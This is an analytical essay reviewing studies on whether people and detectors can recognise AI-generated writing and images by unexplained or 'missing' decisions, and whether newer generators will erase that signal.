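Some people who often use chatbots for writing are very good at recognising generated non-fiction. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* describes a test in which five of them judged 300 English articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro wrote the other half, using the titles and subtitles of the human articles. The five readers' majority verdict was wrong only once. Four readers who didn't use chatbots for writing did little better than guessing on the first 60 articles, although they felt confident.

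The experts' most common clue was wording, especially words that AI models use often, such as "vibrant" and "crucial". They also noticed that people write "says" where models tend to write "notes" or "explains". They cited formulaic structure and a lack of originality almost as often. Originality is about content, and structure partly is too, because a vaguely optimistic conclusion that would suit almost any article suggests that nobody decided what this one should conclude.

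Wording alone seems to be an unreliable sign of AI writing. The reader who relied most on AI vocabulary caught 96.7% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round. The majority misjudged only one article, written by o1-pro, in which the three readers who focused on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few clues. Another reader treated informality as a sign of a human author, which worked well at first, but caught only 16.7% of o1-pro's articles and none once the model had instructions to sound human. Each of these figures comes from one person and 30 articles, so they only suggest a pattern.

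### Rating how much a text contains

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring content directly in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. They asked 19 people with expertise in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text "slop", and used the answers to list faults, including irrelevance and low density (little substance for the text's length). Three professional copy-editors then marked these faults in human and generated news articles and in short generated answers to search queries.

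In the news articles, low density and irrelevance helped predict whether an editor would call the whole piece slop. In the answers, which averaged 55 words, factual errors and poor structure mattered more.

A passage can be dense with information and still be irrelevant. All three editors marked as irrelevant a passage about how Roman physicians repaired the faces of injured gladiators. It contains many facts, so it might score well on density alone, but the editors saw no reason to include them. Including facts for no apparent reason is close to what a missing decision looks like in non-fiction.

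The editors often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a text was slop was around zero on Cohen's kappa, ranging from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. For density it was 0.17, or 0.55 on a statistic less affected by uneven use of a label. Programs did poorly too. The best set of automatic measures, which used only sentence structure, had an AUROC of 0.68. GPT-5, given the same guide as the editors, found 12% of the texts they had called slop. Even a perfect slop detector couldn't reliably tell whether AI wrote a text, because people also write padded and irrelevant articles.

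### Essays, news and short texts

Most of the story features don't apply to essays, which have no protagonist or subplots. A similar test for essays could check whether each example supports the claim next to it, or whether an objection is specific to the argument. The evidence on sameness also extends to essays. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote argumentative essays with a language model produced less varied content as a group. As with the students' repeated apologies, the sameness is visible only when comparing many texts.

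In news, the important decisions include whom to interview and which facts to report. The generators in the expert-reader study had only a title, a subtitle, a length and the name of a publication, so they had no reporting to draw on. Thin content would probably be a much weaker clue if a reporter had given the model notes.

Very short texts may not contain enough choices to judge. Two of Alibaba's models answered a request for a motto about success and wealth with the same line, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". But Schaeffer and colleagues note that people also give identical answers when a request leaves little room for choice, such as completing the phrase "as busy as a".

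## Can people see missing decisions in pictures?

*StoryScope* seems to have no equivalent for pictures. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which people guess whether a human or a generator made a picture and sometimes explain their guess.

### The 2024 art test

In autumn 2024, Scott Alexander tested whether people could tell 24 human pictures from 26 AI ones, in styles from Renaissance painting to digital illustration. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Professional artists averaged 66%, and those who also hated AI art averaged 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 right. Someone with a 60% chance on each picture would do that well about three times in ten billion attempts, so luck can't explain their scores. Skill probably does, although *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) notes that some people may have seen discussions of the test before taking it.

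Alexander threw out AI submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands. He also avoided human pictures with features that generators of the time handled badly, such as readable lettering or wrestlers' tangled limbs. Participants therefore had to rely mostly on subtler differences in style and quality instead of obvious glitches.

These rules also excluded some of the best evidence of decisions. One human picture that was included by mistake shows a character from the game Warhammer, and some participants recognised that the symbols on the uniforms were accurate. Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that he would have disqualified it if he had realised. We can therefore infer little from the median of 60% about how well people could do with more details of this kind to check.

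Many participants seem to have judged by style. Adjusted for the actual mix of pictures, their answers labelled 19th-century art human 75% of the time and digital art human only 31% of the time. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that people who mainly looked for small errors scored 61.9%, while those who guessed which themes a human would paint scored 58.9%. The form listed six strategies, but asking why a detail was there was not among them. Participants wrote 49,268 explanations for six of the pictures, and only 2.9% used words such as "deliberate" or "thoughtful".

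Neither the participants nor the pictures were typical. The participants were readers of one blog who chose to take a test about AI. Alexander picked the AI images from good work that makers of AI art had submitted, and the human pictures were mostly by admired artists. An ordinary AI image would probably be easier to recognise, but an ordinary human picture, such as a beginner's fantasy landscape, might be harder.

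### The ruined gateway

Ilzo's comments on the gateway are much more specific than the form required. The table sorts her main points and gives an innocent explanation for each.

| What Ilzo noticed | Kind of fault | What might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Worn paint, with no hint of the original design | Missing decision | A building style the viewer doesn't know |
| Ornaments that resemble nothing | Missing decision | Symbols of an invented culture |
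| Disks that seem to match but differ in size and colour | Missing decision | Repairs at different dates |
| A doorway on the left column, two and a half arches on the right | Missing decision | Different uses for the two sides |
| Squares that could be either red or blue | Closer to a glitch | Faded paint |
| A border that sticks out along only most of its length | Closer to a glitch | Broken stone |

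Each explanation is plausible by itself, but a defender of the picture needs six of them. A single event, such as a conquest after which new owners rebuilt the right side in their own style, could explain several of the oddities, but Ilzo found no sign of such an event in the picture.

She remarked that human artists go vague when they lack a detail, so it may help to check whatever is in sharp focus. The gateway's ornaments are clear enough to inspect, but a closer look reveals little.

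The gateway is poor evidence, though, that artists can see what others miss. Chen and colleagues report that only 9% of participants judged it human, the lowest share for any of the fifty pictures. Most of those who got it right presumably hadn't analysed the disks. Its style may have been enough to make them think it was AI, since only 16% judged a human artist's digital picture of a giant ship to be human. Ilzo also gave her reasons after she had decided that the gateway was AI, so they may not be what first convinced her.

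### Artists and automatic detectors

*Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people and programs could tell human-made pictures from AI-generated ones with similar subjects. The researchers collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, including anime, watercolour and photography. A program captioned some of these works, and five generators, including Midjourney 6 and DALL·E 3, produced 350 images from the captions. Judging by subject or style would therefore have helped less than in Alexander's test.

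| Who or what judged | Accuracy (%) | Human works called AI (%) | AI images called human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 crowdworkers, nearly all non-artists | 59.2 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| 3,803 professional artists | 75.3 | 23.5 | 25.4 |
| 13 artists experienced at spotting AI | 83.0 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Hive, a commercial detector | 98.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

These figures leave out "not sure" answers. Artists did much better than the crowdworkers, but even the 13 experts wrongly flagged about one human work in five. The percentages work out to about 16 mistakes on 77 human works, so the experts' true error rate could easily be 15% or 30%. In one case, they mistook a human painting of a moonlit bedroom for AI-generated because the shadow of a window latch didn't quite line up with the latch. They later attributed the mismatch to the artist's inattention.

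The researchers also showed the experts six AI images that had fooled many of the professional artists and asked what marked them as AI-generated. Some answers described physical impossibilities. In one supposed watercolour, white marks lie over dark paint, which can't be done with transparent paint. The researchers grouped other answers under "intentionality in details". In one image, the ends of the hair flow in the opposite direction from the rest. Hair can do that, but an artist who draws it that way usually has a reason, such as wind. The experts knew the images were AI-generated, however, so this exercise can't show how often they would find similar faults in human work.

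The experts seem to have used different evidence from Hive. The researchers altered some of the pictures with Glaze, a tool that makes faint changes to protect an artist's style from imitation. Hive then missed 20.6% of the AI images, while the experts missed 9.0%. Faint changes to pixels can mislead a program, but they don't make a badly planned picture look better planned.

But the experts' skill probably came partly from familiarity with particular generators. They caught 87% to 96% of the images from four of the generators but only 65% of those from Adobe Firefly, the newest. The researchers suggest that the experts had learned the irregularities of popular generators and weren't yet used to Firefly's. The Firefly figure comes from only about 23 judgments, so it may be partly due to chance.

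### Tests with newer generators

More recent tests mostly use photographs, in which many details have a cause but nobody chose them. In *What you see is not what you get anymore* (April 2025), Högemann, Betke and Thomas had 104 people judge 50 images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants caught 63.7% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from the best-ranked generator, FLUX.1-dev. In their written reasons, some participants cited flaws such as impossible geometry. For newer generators, they often wrote that an image was "too perfect" or faintly uncanny, which doesn't identify any particular detail.

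Results vary widely with the choice of pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54% on a test with Midjourney images that Pavão had chosen to be difficult. They took about seven seconds per image, which isn't long enough to question many details. But *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that people in their twenties averaged 88.5% on a mix of real portraits and ones made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. That study also tested AI models. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 of the AI portraits it was shown but recognised only 77.3% of the real photographs.

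In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), contemporary artists judged ChatGPT's pastiches of their own work, so they knew the reasons behind the originals. They gave the pastiches an average of 4.83 out of 10 for quality. One of the artists builds up a picture by drawing, erasing, softening and redrawing marks until the surface looks almost ethereal, an effect that ChatGPT's version didn't reproduce. However, the artists knew that the pastiches were AI imitations of their work, which may have lowered the grades.

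### The Monet stunt

On 12 May 2026, the anonymous conceptual artist SHL0MS posted a picture of water lilies on X. He wrote that he had just generated it in the style of Monet, added the site's "Made with AI" label, and asked people to explain in detail what made it inferior to a real Monet. The picture was a cropped image of a real Monet from about 1915 that hangs in the Neue Pinakothek in Munich, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Devious Prankster Posts Real Monet Painting, Tells People It’s AI-Generated*.

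Many of the replies were complaints about missing decisions. PetaPixel's *Someone Shared a Real Monet Painting as AI and Asked for Critiques* collects more than a dozen. One critic thought the AI had mixed up reflections and underwater plants at random. Another preferred a real Monet because it conveyed more information. A third called the background "egregiously vague, like most AI art". Ilzo described vagueness as a habit of human artists, so viewers can use it as evidence that a picture was made by a person or by AI.

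Some people with more knowledge of painting saw reasons for what the critics disliked. The painter Kendric Tonn pointed out that the lily pads lie on a clear plane, with a willow reflected upside down in the water, and judged the picture "a very credible Monet". The art historian A.V. Marraccini recognised the brushwork of a late Monet and attributed the lilacs and purples, which one critic had called a mistake, to a change in how Monet perceived colour. If so, Monet may not have chosen quite the purple that other people see, but the colour is still no reason to suspect that the picture was AI-generated.

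The stunt shows that people can write detailed, confident accounts of missing decisions in a picture even when the painter made a great many decisions, but it can't show how common this is. The figure in the title of Lichtenberg (2026), *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*, is presumably the number of people who saw the post, and most of them never said what they thought. SHL0MS asked only for faults, so people who found none had little reason to reply. Some replies may have been jokes. The crop may also have made the complaints about composition fairer than they seem, because the critics saw only part of the painting.

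The experts' success is hard to interpret for the same reason. Reporters had good reason to quote a painter and an art historian who were right, and nobody counted the experts who were wrong or kept quiet. To measure the effect of the label, a researcher would have to show the painting to randomly chosen groups, telling one that it was AI-generated, another that it was by Monet, and a third nothing. The researcher should repeat this with a generated imitation, to see whether people find more faults in it than in the Monet when the labels are the same.

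### Labels and liking

In experiments with randomly assigned labels, people rate a work lower when they think it is AI-generated. Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Lucas Bellaiche and others in which people liked the same paintings less, and found them less beautiful and profound, when they were labelled as AI-generated. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed a poetry experiment with 466 people in its labelled groups. Participants who believed the poems were by named poets rated them 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who believed an AI program had written them. Some of that difference may come from the poets' names.

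In a 2024 study by Simone Grassini and Mika Koivisto, often mentioned in discussions of the Monet stunt, 201 people rated how much they liked 40 images, half of them AI-generated, and guessed where each came from. They generally preferred the AI images but gave lower ratings to images they believed were AI, whatever the true source. Suspicion may have spoiled their enjoyment, or they may have assumed that a picture they disliked was AI. The study didn't test labels, so Lichtenberg's article is wrong to say that participants marked down works after learning that AI had made them.

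Chen and colleagues found the same connection in Alexander's test. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human if it was their favourite, after allowing for how often they said "human" in general and how human the picture looked to others. The effect was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones. Even the gateway was the favourite of 327 people, and 22% of everyone who judged it thought it was human.

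The participants chose their favourites after judging all the pictures, so it isn't clear whether liking a picture influenced their belief about its origin or the other way round. Both are a problem for a viewer looking for missing decisions, because someone who loves a picture may be generous in finding reasons for its details, and someone who already suspects AI may not try very hard to find any. These experiments measured how much people liked a work, so they don't show how many more details seem pointless under an AI label.

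### False accusations against illustrators

In August 2023, people online accused the Japanese manga illustrator Rui Araizumi of selling a booklet of AI art at Comiket, a comics fair in Tokyo. Araizumi had posted pictures in a style very different from their usual one. According to Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art* (2023), Araizumi answered with videos and screenshots of their work files, which showed the drawing process and the separate layers of each picture.

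The accusers had relied on the change of style rather than on pointless details, but work files answer either complaint well. Like a novelist's drafts, they can include alternatives that the artist tried and dropped, but the artist has to have kept the files. The illustrator David Revoy writes in *Frequent A.I Questions* that he now records every step of his process because of constant accusations.

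Work files can also reveal that a picture mixes human and AI work. In December 2025, fans of the video game Fortnite accused the illustrator Sean Dove of using AI for a picture inspired by Marty McFly from *Back to the Future*. Push Square's *Fortnite Artist Fights Back Against Generative AI Accusations from Fans* (2025) reports that he went through the layers to show that he had made it himself. But he had taken the clocks in the background from Google Images, and he admitted that one of them might be AI. A viewer who found something pointless about a clock could have correctly detected AI there but wrongly concluded that the whole picture was generated.

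### When the viewer doesn't know the reason

Whether someone sees a reason for a detail depends on the viewer as well as the picture. TechNews' *The uncomfortable tension caused by AI in artistic non-realism* describes an artist, anonymous because of earlier false accusations, who makes surreal pictures about mental health. The pictures seem normal at first, but a closer look reveals broken patterns, unnaturally bent limbs and misspelled signs. A viewer who doesn't know what the pictures are about could easily mistake these details for a generator's errors, although the artist chose each of them deliberately.

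Sometimes the reason for a painter's decision is no longer in the picture. Alexander's test included a painting from around 1435 of St Anthony tempted by a heap of gold. Somebody later scraped the gold out, so even careful viewers can't see what is tempting him.

Knowledge of the subject can also make a picture more convincing. One person who took Alexander's test had watched a lot of rocket launches, and was confident that a picture with rocket nozzles was made by a human because every small detail they checked had a recognisable function and was in a sensible place. Someone who hadn't watched launches couldn't have checked this, just as someone who had never seen Warhammer couldn't tell accurate symbols from decoration.

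The strength of an unexplained detail as evidence therefore depends on what the viewer knows. Suppose an expert can't explain 10% of the details in human pictures and 50% of those in generated ones. If a picture is equally likely to be either, one unexplained detail picked at random raises the chance that it is generated to 83%. A newcomer might be unable to explain 45% of the details in human pictures and 50% of those in generated ones, in which case the same finding raises the chance only to 53%.

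Finding ten unexplained details in a picture doesn't necessarily help a newcomer to the genre tell whether AI made it, because that unfamiliarity may account for all ten. Someone who doesn't know Warhammer, for example, won't be able to explain any of the symbols on a uniform. Asking someone who knows the genre would be more useful than finding more unexplained details.

### What a blind test would need

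A fair test of whether missing decisions reveal AI pictures needs pictures whose origin is certain. Alexander accepted human pictures if the artist was famous, if the work dated from before 2018, or if the artist had posted evidence such as preliminary sketches. Other organisers have been less careful. In *Milan Art Institute's Epic AI Error*, the painter Gwenn Seemel (2024) describes a contest whose judges all agreed that her painting was human-made. The organisers told them they were wrong, though she has pictures of the work in progress.

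The human and generated pictures should share subjects and styles, as in Ha and colleagues' study. The human pictures should include work by beginners and careless artists, who are most likely to be falsely accused of using AI. The generated pictures should include ordinary output as well as hand-picked images. They should also include some that a person revised repeatedly, since these may contain many decisions.

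The people who look for unexplained details shouldn't know that the test involves AI. They would mark details in each picture and give any reason they could find for each one. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a similar survey in which 100 people marked suspicious points and explained them. But every picture was AI-generated, so the survey can't show how often people would mark similar points in human work. A separate group should mark glitches. Researchers could then remove the pictures with visible errors and check whether unexplained details still help to identify AI pictures among the rest.

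The artists should write down their reasons for a sample of details before anyone else sees the pictures. Comparing these notes with the viewers' answers would show how often viewers miss a real reason or invent one. Artists can also forget or make up reasons, so it would be better if they wrote the notes while working than afterwards. For the generated pictures, the prompts and edits would show which details a person had asked for.

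The researchers would also have to decide in advance how many unexplained details count as a sign of AI, then test that rule on new pictures. Many of these would have to be made by humans, because ruling out a false-positive rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence would take about 300 human pictures without a single mistake. Confirming Pangram's error rate would likewise take far more than 495 passages.

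## Would the signal survive better generators?

Even if a blind test showed that unexplained details identify today's AI pictures, it might fail on next year's. The claim that missing decisions will outlast other signs of AI depends on four premises:

1. A short prompt contains few of the decisions that a finished work needs.
2. A better generator doesn't add to the decisions the person made.
3. The generator makes no decisions of its own that could pass for an author's.
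4. The lack of decisions shows in the finished work.

### What the person contributes

Short prompts clearly contain few decisions, but some people write long prompts or revise a picture many times, as Bennett Miller did.

The second premise and the limit set by the data-processing inequality both hold if people do exactly the same things with the new generator. But new generators often come with tools that change what people do. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes Sketch, a feature that lets users draw a rough layout for the generator to follow. Users can also place comments on the parts of a picture they want to change, and the model is better than its predecessor at leaving the rest unchanged. Pueyo had complained that each change he asked for broke something else. If later edits preserve earlier ones, a patient user can settle thirty details in thirty edits.

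Other tools in the same release probably reduce the number of decisions users make. Templates for posters and flyers come with some choices already made, and users can now share the prompt behind a picture. One popular prompt shows people what they would have looked like in the 1980s, and the user may contribute little beyond a photo of their face.

### A generator that fills gaps as authors do

No test could separate human stories from those of a generator that produced each possible story exactly as often as human authors would given the same prompt, because the total variation distance between the two distributions would be zero. Some of those authors would write about the widower's second cup, so some of the generated stories would include it too. A reader who asked why there were two cups would find a good answer in the last chapter, even though the user never thought about cups.

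This generator only needs to have learned which details go together. It doesn't need to plan anything, and its lack of decisions doesn't show in the text. A generator that planned the ending first and added the cup to prepare for it would give the reader the same sentence, but it would also undermine the third premise, because it would have something close to an author's reason for adding the cup.

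Real generators are some way from erasing the signal, but single works can pass as human before a whole collection does. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum, using people and programs to judge how similar the narratives were. The generated stories resembled one another more than the human ones did. The most advanced models' stories came close to individual human stories but lacked the variety of a group of human authors. Raising the temperature or telling the models what to avoid didn't help much.

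A simpler experiment shows why the number of works matters. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests. For "Name a tree", 95% of the models' answers were "oak", whereas only 31% of American students in an older survey named it first. If a person and a model are equally likely to have answered, a single "oak" raises the chance that it was a model to 75%. Ten independent models would all say "oak" 60% of the time, but ten students would do so only about once in 120,000 times, so ten "oak" answers are overwhelming evidence. Yet oak is a good answer, and nothing about it looks unchosen.

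### Four kinds of improvement

Generators can improve in several ways, with very different effects on the signal.

| Improvement | Effect on pointless or clashing details | Effect on sameness across works |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner rendering | Little, though they may be easier to see | Little |
| Better coherence between details | Fewer of them | Little, or more sameness |
| Greater variety | More of them, unless the variety suits the work | Less sameness |
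| Access to the user's context and purposes | Fewer of them | Less sameness between users |

Cleaner rendering would remove the odd textures that Pueyo noticed in the sky of the "burn the ships" poster, but the man would still be walking towards the ships. *RS-Gen* (2026) shows that a picture can look convincing and still fail a task that requires the generator to reason about time, cause, space or logic. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2 all scored 94.9 for visual plausibility, but got only 30.0%, 51.4% and 49.4% of the tasks right.

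Better coherence is a more direct threat. Suppose a poster has 20 details and each has a 20% chance of not fitting the rest. The average poster has four misfits, and only about 1% have none. If the chance falls to 2%, 67% of posters have none. Human artists also leave some details unexplained, so once a generator's rate matched theirs, viewers could no longer identify its posters by counting misfits. Better coherence does much less to remove a generator's default choices. The generated stories in *StoryScope* already had higher ratings for unity than the human ones, and were still recognisable by their typical choices.

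Greater variety may only replace defaults with arbitrary details, such as a baobab tree in Leeds. Asking for originality may not even produce variety. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

The biggest problem for the argument is a generator with access to the user's context. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT has been better since May at using paying subscribers' past chats, files and connected Gmail accounts to tailor its responses. Suppose the woman whose prompt for a portrait of her father conveyed only 1 of the 3 bits needed to specify her feeling has written to her sister about him for years. Those emails might supply the other 2 bits. A generator that had read the emails could put a pile of unanswered letters on his desk, a detail she never thought of but that expresses what she feels. A viewer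 who assumed the letters were her idea would be mistaken, but would still understand what they mean.

A generator could also question the user before it starts. A commenter on Uncharted Territories points out that software engineers increasingly have AI interview an expert at length before it builds anything. An image generator that did this would get more decisions from the user rather than compensate for missing ones.

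### Systems that plan, research and check

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, its first image model with a thinking mode, in April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says the mode can turn a basic prompt into a "well-researched and thought-through final image". The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), which closely follows the company's announcement, says that the model can double-check its own outputs, that it will "fill in the gaps for you", and that its results feel "less AI-generated and more intentionally designed". MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) attributes that feel to a better sense of composition and visual taste.

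OpenAI is thus advertising images that appear to reflect decisions, and an image that really looked intentionally designed would pass a test for missing decisions. Quality has also improved in other groups' tests. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored 18 generators on a scale from 1 to 10. For "creative generation", GPT Image 1 scored 5.10, GPT Image 1.5 scored 7.25 and GPT Image 2 scored 8.78, the highest of the 18. But a high score for creativity doesn't show that a viewer could explain the details.

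The results in *RS-Gen* are less favorable to GPT-Image-2, which beat its predecessor on logic (34.1% against 21.2%) but did worse on time (45.9% against 57.6%) and space (50.0% against 62.0%). Both sets of results use the model names that developers see, and OpenAI describes thinking as an option users select in ChatGPT, so the tests may have measured how well the model draws without planning first.

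A model's checks on its own work only help if they find mistakes. *Banana100* (2026) examined summaries of the reasoning behind pictures by Google's Nano Banana Pro, which typically end with a self-assessment. In rare cases the assessment identified a mismatch with the prompt and the model tried again. Much more often the assessment was fully confident, even when the picture had completely failed to follow the prompt. A check like that wouldn't have turned the man on the poster around. However, the study had the model copy images repeatedly, so the model's checks may work better on ordinary requests.

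Planning may also make pictures more alike. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) generated six images from each of a set of long prompts, then did the same using only the first sentence or the first three. In every generator tested, longer prompts gave less varied images, as we would expect if more instructions leave the generator fewer choices. A planning system that expands twenty words into five hundred could avoid this by writing a different plan each time, but its plans may be conventional too. Parikh tested 25 language models with reasoning on and off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

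### Intent or "more accurate filler"

Pueyo's attempt at a picture of a Mesopotamian family shows what a planning system could add. After about twenty tries, he asked Claude what was wrong with the picture. Claude criticized the grinding stones, the oven, the loom, the sheep and the clothing. It also said that the scene looked like a museum display, with too many activities at once. This last complaint is about which things belong in the picture, while the others are about accuracy.

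The list needs some caution because an AI asked for mistakes may find some that aren't there, as people did with the Monet. If the list is mostly right, though, one model could recognise another's poor choices. Pueyo suggested in the comments that a system could use this ability before and after drawing. It would work out what a Mesopotamian household contained, check the facts, improve the composition, write a very detailed prompt and then check the picture. He thought this would give "massive amounts of intent, even if not human".

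The commenter he was answering called the result "more accurate filler", arguing that the only intent in the picture is what the user typed and that every later step just improves how the generator fills in the rest. The commenter also argued that words can't convey most of what matters in art. In their example, an artist could capture a painting's essence after studying it, but couldn't reproduce it well after reading a whole book describing it.

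The commenter has the better case if "intent" means what the user intended. The user asked for a family in 2000 BC, and fact-checking can't reveal what else they wanted to say about it. But Pueyo asked for a picture in which every element is truthful and says something about how people lived. A loop could produce that, for example by including a loom because weaving occupied much of the household's day.

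Which of them is using the word correctly matters little for detection, because filler that is accurate and well chosen will look intended either way. The commenter's point about words is more relevant. If it is right, plans written in words should leave recognisable gaps in whatever words describe badly, such as the handling of paint. Generators can now also work from sketches and reference photos, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

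Pueyo expects AI to acquire "much more depth of intent" in the long term, though he gives no date. He thinks this will make people like AI art more, but still less than human work. If he is right, the fault he identified in the posters will become rarer, and his method of judging them will no longer work for recognising AI.

### What has changed across model generations

The most useful evidence would come from repeating the same test for missing decisions on successive generations of models. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for text or images, or repeated *StoryScope* on later models. Russell and colleagues call narrative features "a more durable basis" for identifying authorship because altering them takes major rewriting. That is a good reason to think the features will survive light editing, but a weaker reason to think they will persist in a new model's output, since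 the model writes its own first draft and has nothing to rewrite.

Several groups have tracked variety in shorter texts, with mixed results. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) studied 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests from real users and listed original uses for ten objects, such as a shoe. The researchers measured the average distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models from the same period. This distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the lists of uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the open-ended requests.

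Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that part of this trend depends on the measure. They took one open model per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families and compared them on 25 measures of content and form. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. A measure like the one Patel and colleagues used showed different models converging by 10.0%, whereas matching responses sentence by sentence showed them diverging by 9.6%. Sentence matching also agreed better with people's judgments of meaning in a test on 90 pairs of responses.

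Parikh's results vary by company. He scored each model by how surprising its one-word answers were, in bits, given the other models' answers. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, with GPT falling from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude fell from 2.29 to 1.00 with Opus 4.5, but Fable 5 then scored 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. When Parikh separated small models from large ones, he found no clear trend across the companies. A higher score also doesn't always mean more variety. Fable 5, for example, answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked for a cheese.

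Individual models seem to be repeating themselves more, while it is unclear whether different companies' models are converging. Neither trend suggests that homogeneity will disappear soon, but it could, because much of it comes from how developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that models without this extra training wrote substantially more varied continuations of Reddit conversations than the assistants built from them. Parikh found that the largest shift towards conventional answers happened during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example responses. One open model's score fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 at that stage, although part of the drop came from learning to answer the question at all.

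Published work may also lack the sameness of raw output. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction and found that vocabulary had recently become more varied, by 18.9% on one measure. It suggests that authors adopt AI tools unevenly and edit the output. But vocabulary is a poor guide to overall variety. In *SlopBench* (2026), models used a wider vocabulary than the human texts in all 72 comparisons, and Mistral Large scored in the middle for vocabulary but repeated its openings heavily.

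*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) measured how varied generated images of the same kinds of object were. Real photographs scored 54.15. Four research generators, in order of release, scored 17.04 (BigGAN), 22.47 (ADM), 47.86 (LDM) and 49.95 (DiT), so better generators were also more varied. But the newest of the four dates from 2022. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer image models still often produce similar pictures despite their higher quality. No published study seems to track how variety changes across versions of a commercial generator such as OpenAI's.

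### What developers have reason to change

Developers often train models on ratings, which tend to reward output that nobody dislikes. Suppose three reviewers give one picture 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, and another 5, 5 and 1. The first has the higher average, although two of the three reviewers prefer the second. Parikh also cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that reward models, which score outputs during training, rate the most common answers higher.

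In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), creative professionals largely agreed that they liked an advertisement by GPT-Image-1.5. Their scores for the visual appeal of one by Flux-2-Pro ranged from 1 to 4, and one reviewer compared it to luxury fashion photography. A company that wants dependable results would probably choose GPT-Image-1.5.

But pictures can be widely liked without being full of pointless details. One reviewer praised the GPT-Image-1.5 advertisement for leaving enough space for overlays, which is a good reason to leave part of an advertisement empty. Paying customers want details that serve a purpose, and they will often accept a conventional layout. Commercial pressure may therefore remove arbitrary details faster than it removes defaults.

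Developers also face some pressure to make output more varied. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) argues that variety affects how useful an image generator is, and offers an efficient way to increase it. OpenAI's notes for June 2026 describe formatting in ChatGPT's answers as "less templated and more intentionally designed", so the company apparently considers looking formulaic a drawback.

A published list of narrative habits could speed this up. OpenAI has already trained goblins and teaser phrases out of its models, and a developer could do the same with the habits *StoryScope* found, since the dataset is public. The developer could reward stories that leave the theme unstated or add a subplot until the generator did each as often as human authors do. A detector that checked those choices one at a time would then fail.

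Human and generated stories could still differ in which choices occur together. Suppose half of human stories leave the theme unstated and half have an ambiguous ending, with 40% doing both and 40% doing neither. A generator trained to do each half the time, but independently, would do both in 25% of its stories and neither in another 25%. Each choice would look normal by itself, but the two would appear together or not at all in 80% of human stories and only 50% of generated ones. The developer could also train on that pair, but 30 features with two options each make 435 pairs and about a billion combinations. Training against a list is therefore unlikely to reproduce the way authors combine their choices. Training on more human fiction might reproduce it, and developers have reasons to do that even if no one publishes a list.
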